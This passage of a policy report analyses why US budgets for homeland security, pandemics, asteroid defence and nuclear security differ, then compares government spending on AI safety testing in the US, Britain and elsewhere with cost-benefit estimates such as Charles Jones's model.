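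The students offered almost the same amount to remove a risk ten times as large, so their answers are poor evidence of how much they value safety. The answers may be better evidence of what they would pay to stop worrying, and accurate information might reassure them for less money than armed guards would. Democratic governments have good reason to give deliberate violence some extra weight, but not to treat every expression of fear as a considered judgement about spending.

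### Money without a disaster

Some budgets grew without a disaster. Congress paid to secure Soviet weapons in 1991, before any terrorist had stolen one, and funded preparations for bird flu in 2005, before the virus could spread easily between people. NASA's asteroid budget rose about eightyfold after 2009, mostly because of plans for astronauts and spacecraft.

Birkland's definition can cover part of the asteroid case, because it includes events that reveal a possible future harm. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and a House committee soon asked NASA for a plan to find large objects that might hit the Earth. But no such event preceded the later funding increases. A programme that costs a few hundred million dollars a year can grow with the support of one agency and a few legislators, whereas the $65.3 billion pandemic plan needed a majority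 in both houses of Congress to care about it at the same time.

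## How agencies, committees and budget rules shape the money

The people who write budgets and the rules they work under may help explain why the asteroid budget grew, and why a country badly frightened by Covid declined to pay for a pandemic plan. Public fear cannot explain either outcome.

### Starting from last year's budget

Congress and the agencies deal with thousands of programmes a year and cannot rethink each one, so they usually start from what each received last year and argue about small changes. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the resulting pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of near stability broken by occasional large jumps.

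*Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner 2012) examines almost 4,000 yearly changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2008. The great majority lay between a 5% cut and a 15% increase, but many were very large, including some increases of more than 150%. The same pattern appears in seventeen broader categories and in total federal spending since 1791. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues 2009) found it in other countries too, and linked the differences between countries to their political institutions. Jones later co-wrote a warning that a common way of fitting a precise mathematical law to such data is unreliable (summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*). This casts doubt on the exact distribution of budget changes, but not on the mixture of small changes and big jumps.

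Junior officials can agree on small policy changes among themselves, but large ones need the attention of a cabinet secretary or the president, who have little to spare. Large changes therefore tend to come when an event has discredited the existing policy and an alternative is ready.

Homeland security fits this well. Its budget doubled in a year after the September 2001 attacks, and fifteen years later it was still more than twice as large as in 2002. Asteroid spending fits too, although the jumps came close together. NASA spent less than $4 million a year on asteroids until 2009. Dreier's figures show that in the following ten years, the yearly change fell within Baumgartner's usual range only twice. Large percentage increases are easier to make in a budget of $20 million than in one of $20 billion.

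A budget account's total can stay level while the funding within it changes more. For example, the 2027 request would keep the nuclear nonproliferation account about level but make a 14% cut to the part that keeps bomb material away from terrorists.

The main preparedness grant to states shrank by an average of slightly under 2% a year between fiscal 2002 and 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The cut in a typical year was small enough that nobody had to decide to abandon preparedness. Congress voted much larger sums during outbreaks, but these were one-off, so they did not raise the starting point for the next budget.

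Basing each budget on the previous year's explains why funding gaps between threats last, but not which threat gets a large increase in the first place. If homeland security started with twelve times as much money as pandemics and grew by 5% a year, pandemic funding growing by 15% a year would take about 27 years to catch up.

### Defence and civilian accounts

When Congress limits total spending, a programme's chances of funding depend partly on which other programmes it competes with. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set one limit for national defence and another for everything else that Congress funds each year. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* (2025).

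| Fiscal 2024 | Defence | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 886.4 | 703.7 |
| Emergency money above the limit | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| Disaster relief above the limit | 0 | 20.4 |
| Other exemptions | 0 | 5.1 |
| Total appropriated | 953.8 | 785.7 |

When defense and non-defense spending had separate limits, cancelling a weapon did not free money for vaccines. Pandemic preparedness, asteroid searches and most of homeland security had to share the smaller, non-defense limit with schools, housing and medical research.

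The two limits treated defence and other spending alike in some respects. Both rose by 1% for fiscal 2025, and emergency money added about 8% to each in 2024. Defence had a clearer advantage when the special war accounts were in use. The Cato Institute calculates that money outside the ordinary budget averaged 18% of the Defense Department's funding from fiscal 2001 to 2023.

Defence status does not explain how well the four threats were funded relative to their ordinary needs. Securing nuclear material counts as defence spending, but it was not the best funded of the four, and it competes for money with warheads, which receive far more. About three-quarters of homeland security money went to departments other than Defense, and it still grew enormously. Asteroid defence is also civilian, and it did not struggle for funding. Only pandemics, a civilian concern that was neglected, fit the idea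 that defence status determines funding.

Defence seems to be doing better in the current budget round, although the 2023 law's limits covered only fiscal 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion. The administration had wanted almost $69 billion of defence money as a one-time payment. The committee moved that money into the regular yearly bill to make it "stable, sustainable, and predictable", according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*.

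That sum is about twenty times the entire request for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency. ASPR requests $3.3 billion in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, $355 million less than Congress provided for 2026. Funding for BARDA, which supports new vaccines and treatments, would fall from $1.05 billion to $654 million, but a separate line for pandemic preparedness and biodefence would rise from $10 million to $327 million. The Senate committee argued that one-time cash cannot build up military capacity. It cannot build up vaccine manufacturing capacity either, because factories need staff and maintenance every year.

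### Emergency money

Since 1990, Congress has been able to exempt spending from its own limits by designating it as an emergency requirement (Aherne 2023, *Budget Enforcement Rules*). If Congress can use this exemption after a disaster but not before one, it is likely to spend heavily on a threat once the harm has begun and little between disasters.

Under the U.S. Code, money to prevent deaths can qualify as emergency funding, but only if the need is sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. "Unforeseen" means "not predicted or anticipated as an emerging need". A pandemic that specialists have been predicting for years would fail this test, and more accurate forecasts would only make that clearer.

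However, nobody enforces the definition. As the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress and the president can together designate any amount for any purpose as emergency spending, and in 2024 they did so for $234 million of research equipment and facilities at the National Science Foundation. Any senator can challenge a designation, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Congress used emergency money for bird flu in 2005, before a pandemic had started. The rules therefore allow emergency funding for prevention, but legislators rarely agree to use it unless they face an immediate disaster.

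Two narrower exemptions from the spending limit favour response over preparedness more strictly. The formula for the yearly disaster relief allowance includes average relief funding over the past ten years, excluding the highest and lowest years, so expensive disasters create room for more relief later. The allowance rose from $20.4 billion for fiscal 2024 to $22.9 billion for 2025. Preparedness has no similar formula. The wildfire exemption covers only the "emergency and unpredictable aspects" of firefighting, so clearing brush beforehand has to fit under the limit.

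Congress has exempted one kind of preventive spending from the budget limits. In fiscal 2024 it allowed about $2.5 billion above them, mostly to review disability claims and fight health-care fraud, presumably because these efforts recover more than they cost. The campaign group Prevent Epidemics proposed a similar exemption, a "Health Defense Operations" designation, for selected programmes to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

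The Heritage Foundation's *A Proposed "Health Defense Operations" Slush Fund Won't Protect U.S. From Future Pandemics* objects that the proposal is modeled on the overseas war account, which was supposed to be temporary but became a way around the budget limits for almost twenty years. The objection is fair, since unlimited exemptions attract unrelated spending. But the wildfire and anti-fraud exemptions are each capped at a fixed amount, and a health exemption with a similar cap would be much harder to abuse.

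Pandemic spending closely matches the predicted pattern. According to the Cato Institute, emergency spending reached about $3 trillion in fiscal 2020, a third of all the money Congress made available that year. That was more than forty times the cost of the preparedness plan that Congress later declined to fund. Emergency rules explain less of the spending on the other threats. Homeland security funding stayed high in the regular budget long after 2001, and funding for asteroid defence grew without emergency money.

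### Eighty-eight committees

The 9/11 Commission's *Unity of Effort in the Congress* reported in 2004 that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. One expert told the commission that this was perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development. The commission wanted no more than one committee in each chamber to oversee the department and one subcommittee to fund it. It expected Congress to be hard to persuade, because members value their committee assignments almost as much as the boundaries of their districts.

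Congress did not consolidate oversight of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Annenberg Public Policy Center later counted 92 committees and subcommittees overseeing the department, plus 27 other congressional groups. The Heritage Foundation's *Politics Over Security* put the number at 108, compared with 36 for the much larger Defense Department. Defense Daily's *House Chairs Agree To Work More Closely With Homeland Security Committee* reported that ten House committee chairs eventually agreed to cooperate on regular bills for DHS but kept their separate powers.

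Homeland security funding grew faster than almost anything else in government, although critics say that this arrangement leaves a department without strong supporters. A statement to the House Rules Committee (2014) argued that Congress could not support DHS as well as the House Armed Services Committee supports the Defense Department. One reason funding still grew may be that a single appropriations subcommittee in each chamber writes the department's yearly funding bill, whatever the other committees do. Involving many committees may also give more members a programme to defend.

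Divided oversight probably does more damage to how the money is used. In *Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight*, the Sunnylands-Aspen Task Force, which included the 9/11 Commission's two chairmen, found that by 2013 Congress had never passed a bill setting overall priorities for DHS. Former Senator Bob Graham said the country was less safe from biological attack than it would have been with a programme aimed at the most serious threats. The task force also complained that DHS spent 66 work-years answering Congress in 2009, but that was less than 0.1% of the department's staff time.

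The way Congress divides the yearly budget is a bigger obstacle to comparing threats. The appropriations committees give each of their twelve subcommittees a separate total. The subcommittee for commerce, justice and science funds asteroid searches, the one for energy and water funds nuclear security, and the one for labor, health and education provides most of the money for pandemic preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security has its own subcommittee. None of these four subcommittees has to consider whether some of its money would do more good in another's bill.

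### Who gains from the spending

A $150 million contract can keep a laboratory open and costs each American less than fifty cents. The laboratory's managers and workers, and its state's senators, have good reason to campaign for the contract, while taxpayers have almost no reason to oppose it. The people who gain from prevention are as scattered as the taxpayers, and most will never know that a programme saved them, so they are unlikely to campaign for it. We would therefore expect a threat to attract more money when work on it benefits particular companies, states or laboratories.

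The asteroid budget partly supports this. NASA's DART test gave the laboratory that managed it a new planetary mission, and the total asteroid budget rose in 2018. But while DART's funding rose from $16 million to $41 million, spending on the search for asteroids fell from $44 million to $35 million, according to Dreier's figures. Search spending rose to $59 million the next year. In 2018 NASA had also made planetary defence a major programme in its own right, alongside Mars exploration, which gave it a more secure place in the budget.

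Nuclear security shows a similar difference. In 2026 Congress appropriated $809 million for nonproliferation research, much of it at American national laboratories, and only $86 million for guarding nuclear material and plants abroad. The 2027 request would increase the research budget and cut the budget for security abroad. The Energy Department gives other reasons for the cuts, including money left over from 2026, so the numbers do not prove that the laboratories' influence mattered. Still, security at foreign nuclear sites has few supporters in Congress. By contrast, after 2001 every state received a minimum homeland security grant, which gave almost all senators funding to defend, even where an attack was very unlikely.

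Pandemic funding fits this pattern less well. Congress did not fund the 2021 plan, even though it set aside $24.2 billion for vaccines and vaccine manufacturers would have gained from it. Organised beneficiaries seem most useful to a programme small enough to fit into a larger bill without much argument. A plan costing tens of billions of dollars draws opposition from others who want the money.

### The official's fear of blame

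Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, so the country loses $45 million a year on it. But keeping the measure is safer for the official in charge, who does not pay the $50 million and would probably lose the job if an attack succeeded soon after the measure ended.

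This incentive should push spending towards threats where the public could trace a failure to a particular decision. It should also make existing protection hard to cut. Airport security is the clearest example. If a minister dismissed most of the air marshals and hijackers then boarded a plane, the public would blame the minister, even if no marshal would have been on that flight. Responsibility for pandemic deaths is much harder to assign, as Covid showed.

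Fear of blame does not always lead to spending. Congress provided no money for the asteroid search it ordered in 2005. Whatever its members intended, NASA would have been the obvious one to blame if astronomers had missed a dangerous asteroid. The budget for securing nuclear material is also small, even though an official who failed to prevent a nuclear terrorist attack would face enormous blame. Perhaps this is because thieves would probably steal the material abroad, where another government is responsible for guarding it.

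British, Canadian and Australian officials also fear blame for a successful attack, but their governments spent proportionately far less on homeland security than the United States did. Fear of blame can therefore help explain why the American budget did not fall after 2009, but not why it rose so much higher than theirs.

### Cost-benefit review for regulations but not budgets

Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations and submit the analysis to the White House budget office before issuing the rules. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies may adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs, unless the law requires otherwise. Congress faces no such test when it appropriates money. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, but it does not normally judge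 whether the results are worth the money.

The two best-studied measures against hijacking are hardened cockpit doors, which the government required airlines to install by regulation, and air marshals, whom it pays for through appropriations. Stewart and Mueller estimated that the doors cost $800,000 for each life saved and the marshals $180 million. One pair of measures is not enough to show that regulatory review made the difference, especially as Congress wanted stronger doors anyway. But an agency would find it very difficult to defend a regulation that cost $180 million per life saved.

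There are reasonable arguments for leaving appropriations out. Elected legislators may want to weigh fairness, reassurance or national duty in ways a calculation misses, and an unelected reviewer should not overrule them. But Congress could still ask for an estimate without being bound by it.

A lack of cost-benefit analysis better explains why weak programmes survive than why strong ones go unfunded. NASA's specialists compared costs and benefits before Congress set its 2005 asteroid target, yet the search received no new funds for years. A regulation that passes review can go ahead because companies pay most of the cost, but a public programme still needs Congress to fund it. The 2021 pandemic plan would probably have passed a cost-benefit test easily, but senators were arguing about inflation, debt and the size of a much larger bill.

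### When other countries share the benefit

Some protection is a global public good, a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose a country could build a disease-detection network that costs $100 million a year and prevents $500 million of harm, 8% of it ($40 million) within its own borders. The world would gain $400 million overall, but the country would lose $60 million, so a government that considers only its own interests will not build the network.

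A group of countries that together receive 60% of the network's benefit could gain by building it, because they would spend $100 million to prevent $300 million of harm to themselves. If each paid in proportion to its benefit, the first country would pay about $13 million and receive $40 million of benefits. It would gain even more by leaving the group, because the remaining members would receive $260 million of benefits and should be willing to cover the whole cost. If enough members reason this way, nobody builds the network.

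Shulman and Thornley give a much larger example, involving catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate that lowering the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point over the next decade would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if the benefit comes ten years from now and the discount rate is 7%. A programme that achieved this for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost.

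Terrorism fits the prediction, since airport checks and border guards mainly protect the country that pays for them. Pandemics fit only in part. The theory predicts the shortage of international money for disease surveillance. But the United States would gain about $61 billion by building its own share of vaccine capacity even if no other country did, so other countries' refusal to pay is no reason for it to turn down such a programme.

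Spending on asteroid detection doesn't fit the prediction. Finding a dangerous asteroid protects whichever country lies in its path, yet the United States is paying for a $1.6 billion telescope that is hard to justify by the American lives it might save alone. The cost is small for such a rich country, and the money supports American science and industry. The United States also paid to protect nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, probably because it saw itself as a likely target for any stolen bomb.

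### Attempts to compare threats

Since 2008, Britain has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a secret government assessment. For each threat, officials describe a plausible worst case, estimate how likely it is and score its harm from one to five. This puts terrorism, disease, floods and industrial accidents on the same chart, a comparison that most budget processes don't make.

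The register's scores are too coarse for setting budgets. In the 2023 edition, the highest score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so an attack that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed 500,000 would get the same score. The register also does not estimate what it would cost to reduce each risk, so ministers cannot use it to work out where extra spending would do the most good. Pandemic influenza was among the highest-rated threats for years before Covid, but Britain entered 2020 with a poor plan. There is no clear evidence that the register has led the government to move money from one threat to another.

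The United States tried something similar with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which passed with support from both parties, as Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks*. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of threats that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction within thirty years. Willis and colleagues (2024) carried it out at RAND. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Ordinary terrorism is too small to qualify, so the assessment could not compare it, the best-funded of the four threats, with the others.

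The Act's five sections in the U.S. Code cover definitions, the assessment, a report, emergency planning and rules for interpreting the law, and none is devoted to funding. No budget change since the assessment appeared in October 2024 is clearly due to it. NEO Surveyor's funding followed a construction schedule that NASA had set two years earlier, and the administration's 2027 request would cut the budget of the main federal agency for pandemic emergencies.

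## What governments now spend on AI safety

Artificial intelligence is one of the threats in RAND's assessment. Researchers worry that advanced AI systems could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or that developers could lose control of the systems. The main American office that tests for these dangers has a $10 million annual appropriation, while NASA has about 34 times as much for asteroids in fiscal 2026.

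### What counts as AI safety spending

AI safety spending here means money for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, researching how to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and paying officials who oversee AI companies. It excludes general AI security and the much larger sums governments spend on using AI. The American total depends heavily on the definition used.

| What is counted | Amount | Compared with the first row |
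|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the AI testing office, appropriated for fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | 1 |
| The same, with one year's share of a loan | $15 million | 1.5 times |
| All AI work at its parent agency, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 5.6 times |
| Federal commitments to AI for science, July 2026 | over $5 billion | over 500 times |

The parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The $56 million figure comes from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It includes general research on measuring AI systems, much of which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

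The last row covers 278 projects in the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up research with AI (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). None of this is safety spending. If agencies relabelled 1% of it as safety research, much as they relabelled other spending as counterterrorism after 2001, American safety spending would look six times as large.

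The narrow figure also misses some real safety work, such as the Energy Department's tests of AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

### CAISSI's money and its tasks

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security and foreign AI. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies volunteer their models for its tests and do not have to act on the results.

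President Trump signed the office's 2026 appropriation on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress provided "up to" $10 million, in wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so the office could receive less. The office also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year.

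The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what the office would need to do its work under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the office is meant to test American and foreign models, develop standards, bring experts into government and share its findings with other agencies and companies. IFP estimated the staff needed for each task, partly by interviewing organisations that test AI, and assumed each technical expert would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads.

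| Task | Yearly cost, in millions |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 |
| Computing, contracts, management and other costs | about $32 |
| Total | $84 |

A cheaper version, at $26 million, would run basic tests for the most serious risks but have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or other countries. Both figures are estimates of what the assigned tasks would cost, not of whether the benefits would be worth the money. IFP also campaigns for a larger budget. In April 2026 it joined more than twenty other groups and companies in asking House appropriators for more money for NIST's AI work. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), did not name a sum.

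### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The administration and members of Congress have proposed several increases. By early December 2026, none had become law.

| Proposal | Amount for CAISSI | Type | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's budget, April | $27 million | Request | Sent to Congress |
| House spending bill, May | up to $15 million | Appropriation | Approved in committee, 32–28 |
| Senate spending bill, November | None given in the summary | Appropriation | Released by the committee |
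| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Authorization | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Authorization | Discussion draft |

The president's request would pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, even though the administration wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, according to slides from NIST (2026). But the administration prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which IFP considers significantly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help.

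The House Appropriations Committee (2026) told NIST to use part of the $15 million in the House bill for grants on securing AI chips and verifying where they are. These grants could help stop smuggling, but they would leave less money for testing models. The full committee approved the bill on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

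The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but does not give CAISSI's share. Negotiations were still under way when the Stand Up for Science Foundation published *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under the stopgap law, CAISSI is operating at its 2026 rate of $10 million. Last year it also had a loan, which was meant to last only until the end of September. Unless officials have replaced it, CAISSI now has about a third less than it had last year.

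The $100 million figure comes from a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the office a permanent basis in law. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a House rule prevents new bills from authorizing funding for an agency above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for this office was $20 million.

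At the Science Committee's meeting in June, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He conceded that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. The committee approved the bill unanimously. But by September, Congress had stalled on AI legislation, and some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

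House appropriators propose $15 million for the office, which is below the $20 million authorization ceiling, so raising the ceiling might change little. The administration could increase the office's budget without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of its $1.1 billion research account. Moving 2% of that discretionary money to the office would provide about $15 million.

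### Lost directors and unpublished tests

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

The president's budget request in April included $5 million for the office to research and publish assessments of AI models. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

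In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the US center for AI safety to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the officials because they feared reprisals against current staff. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that displease AI companies. Others think working more closely with the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

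Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and asked his science advisers to report on AI's risks. The Washington Examiner reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the force. Its spending plans and how it will work with CAISSI are not yet clear. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety agreement, but the administration has not said how it will check that they do.

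These events make the budget a poor guide to what the office can achieve. The office reportedly has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on keeping models under human control. Yet its tests seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision to restrict exports of two Anthropic models. In recent safety documents, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their models and CAISSI with none, according to Transformer. CAISSI may have reported some privately, but outsiders cannot judge that work.

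### Research money in other American agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research at American universities, including some on AI safety. NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which announced $10.9 million of grants in 2023. NSF also pays for related work through its ordinary computer science grants, so any yearly total would depend on which of those the analyst counted as safety research.

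NSF's overall budget will affect universities' capacity to do AI safety research. Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026. For 2027, the president requested $4.0 billion, while the Senate committee recommended $8.8 billion. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, about 20% less than in 2026, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, has paid for work on AI systems that keep functioning when an enemy tries to deceive them. The methods may also make civilian systems more reliable, but the purpose is usually to make military equipment work. The AI Action Plan recommended a DARPA programme on understanding how AI models work inside and keeping them under control, with help from NSF and the testing office, CAISI. IFP compares its $84 million estimate to the cost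 of a medium-sized DARPA project. One project of that size could be several times CAISI's yearly budget, so leaving it out would greatly understate American spending on AI safety.

### Britain and other governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar work with much more money. Its website has listed its government funding as £66 million a year, or between $80 million and $90 million. That fits the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British budget. It also fits Transformer's estimate, which included the loan, that the British budget was almost six times CAISI's. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, although Britain's economy is only about an eighth the size of America's.

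IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain. That figure seems too high. Britain spends £66 million a year on testing, about 0.005% of its roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending. The same share of the $7 trillion US federal budget would be about $350 million, still 35 times CAISI's appropriation.

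UK AISI also awards grants for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. That total covers several rounds of grants, not a single year, and some of it comes from companies, including OpenAI, and from Canada's AI safety institute, so not all of it is British public spending. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body, budgeted £59 million over several years for research into AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

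Other governments have announced smaller sums. The table converts them very roughly into US dollars per year.

| Body | Funding | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | $80 million to $90 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at the start, in 2024 | $50 million if spent in one year |
| CAISSI | $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan, fiscal 2026 | $15 million |
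| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | $7 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | $5 million if spread over four years |

The EU AI Office's spending is the hardest to compare. Only part of its money goes to safety, because it enforces the European Union's AI law and promotes European AI as well as studying dangerous models. But unlike CAISI and UK AISI, it has legal powers over companies, and a regulator can make companies pay for their own tests.

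Japan, South Korea and Singapore put their institutes inside existing agencies, research centres or universities. The institutes rely partly on staff and equipment their hosts already had, so even an exact budget would understate an institute's cost. The five bodies in the table together have less than $200 million a year. This total is incomplete, and some figures date from 2024 or 2025, but adding the smaller institutes would probably not change it much.

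### Spending on AI development

The $5 billion for AI in science is about 500 times CAISI's appropriation, but it is not a yearly budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that it includes research awards, data collections and facilities, and that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Some of it may therefore replace other research spending instead of adding to the total. The comparison shows how much more the government is committing to the use of AI than to CAISI, but not how much its spending has grown.

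Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported about $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is more than 2,000 times the yearly total for the five government bodies.

The ratio is striking, but it is a poor guide to the right budget for safety. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell what the machines produce, and some of the buildings serve ordinary cloud customers. A testing office needs access to the finished models and needs staff who understand them. Its costs rise when companies release more models, or models that are harder to test, but they need not double when a company buys twice as many chips. IFP notes that a tester may have to try many ways of setting up a model to find out what it can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see how it reached its answers.

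### What companies and charities spend on safety

AI companies also test their own models and do much of the world's research on controlling them. They do not publish comparable figures for what this costs, and their public commitments are weak evidence of what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

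Staff numbers offer another rough way to estimate spending. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, in companies, universities and charities. They would cost about $210 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per government expert, or $600 million at $1 million each, which may be closer to what leading companies pay. Neither total includes computing power for experiments, and both are probably too low for 2026 because the field was growing quickly.

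Any estimate of spending on AI safety depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon clearly counts. Training it to follow instructions more reliably is harder to classify, because it may reduce the risk of losing control of the model, but it also makes the product more useful, so companies would pay for it anyway.

Charitable spending is easier to trace because many foundations publish their grants. Published tallies suggest that charities spent roughly $100 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and that the largest share came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Much larger sums may follow. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to medical research and to protecting society from the risks of AI, but did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend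 it.

Adding these estimates to government budgets would count some work twice. McAleese's staff estimate may include a charity researcher who also receives a grant from Coefficient Giving. Company contributions to the Alignment Project fund grants that a government institute awards. Private money also cannot replace every kind of public testing, because government testers can use classified information about weapons that outside researchers usually cannot see.

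## How much spending on AI safety cost-benefit analysis would justify

CAISI's $10 million appropriation comes to about three cents per American. Two published calculations would justify far more government spending, even counting only the benefits to people alive today. One implies trillions of dollars a year for AI safety in the United States and the other about $1 billion, although both use a risk from AI of roughly 1% over ten years. The amounts differ so much because the calculations are based on different assumptions about what the money could achieve.

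### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the larger estimate in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his model a household divides its income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. AI might kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The household chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

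Here u(c) is the household's wellbeing from what it consumes now, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the wellbeing its members can expect from the rest of their lives, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. The household should keep adding to x until one more dollar of safety is worth no more to it than one more dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means:

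s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the risk itself he uses 1% over the next two decades. He measures the value of a life in years of consumption. Ten million dollars, divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023, is about 180. The result is:

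0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP on AI safety could be right. For the United States, that would be more than $550 billion a year, since 1% of its GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026).

In the full model, the effectiveness of more spending depends on how much the household already spends. The baseline case assumes that half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects this share.

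| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

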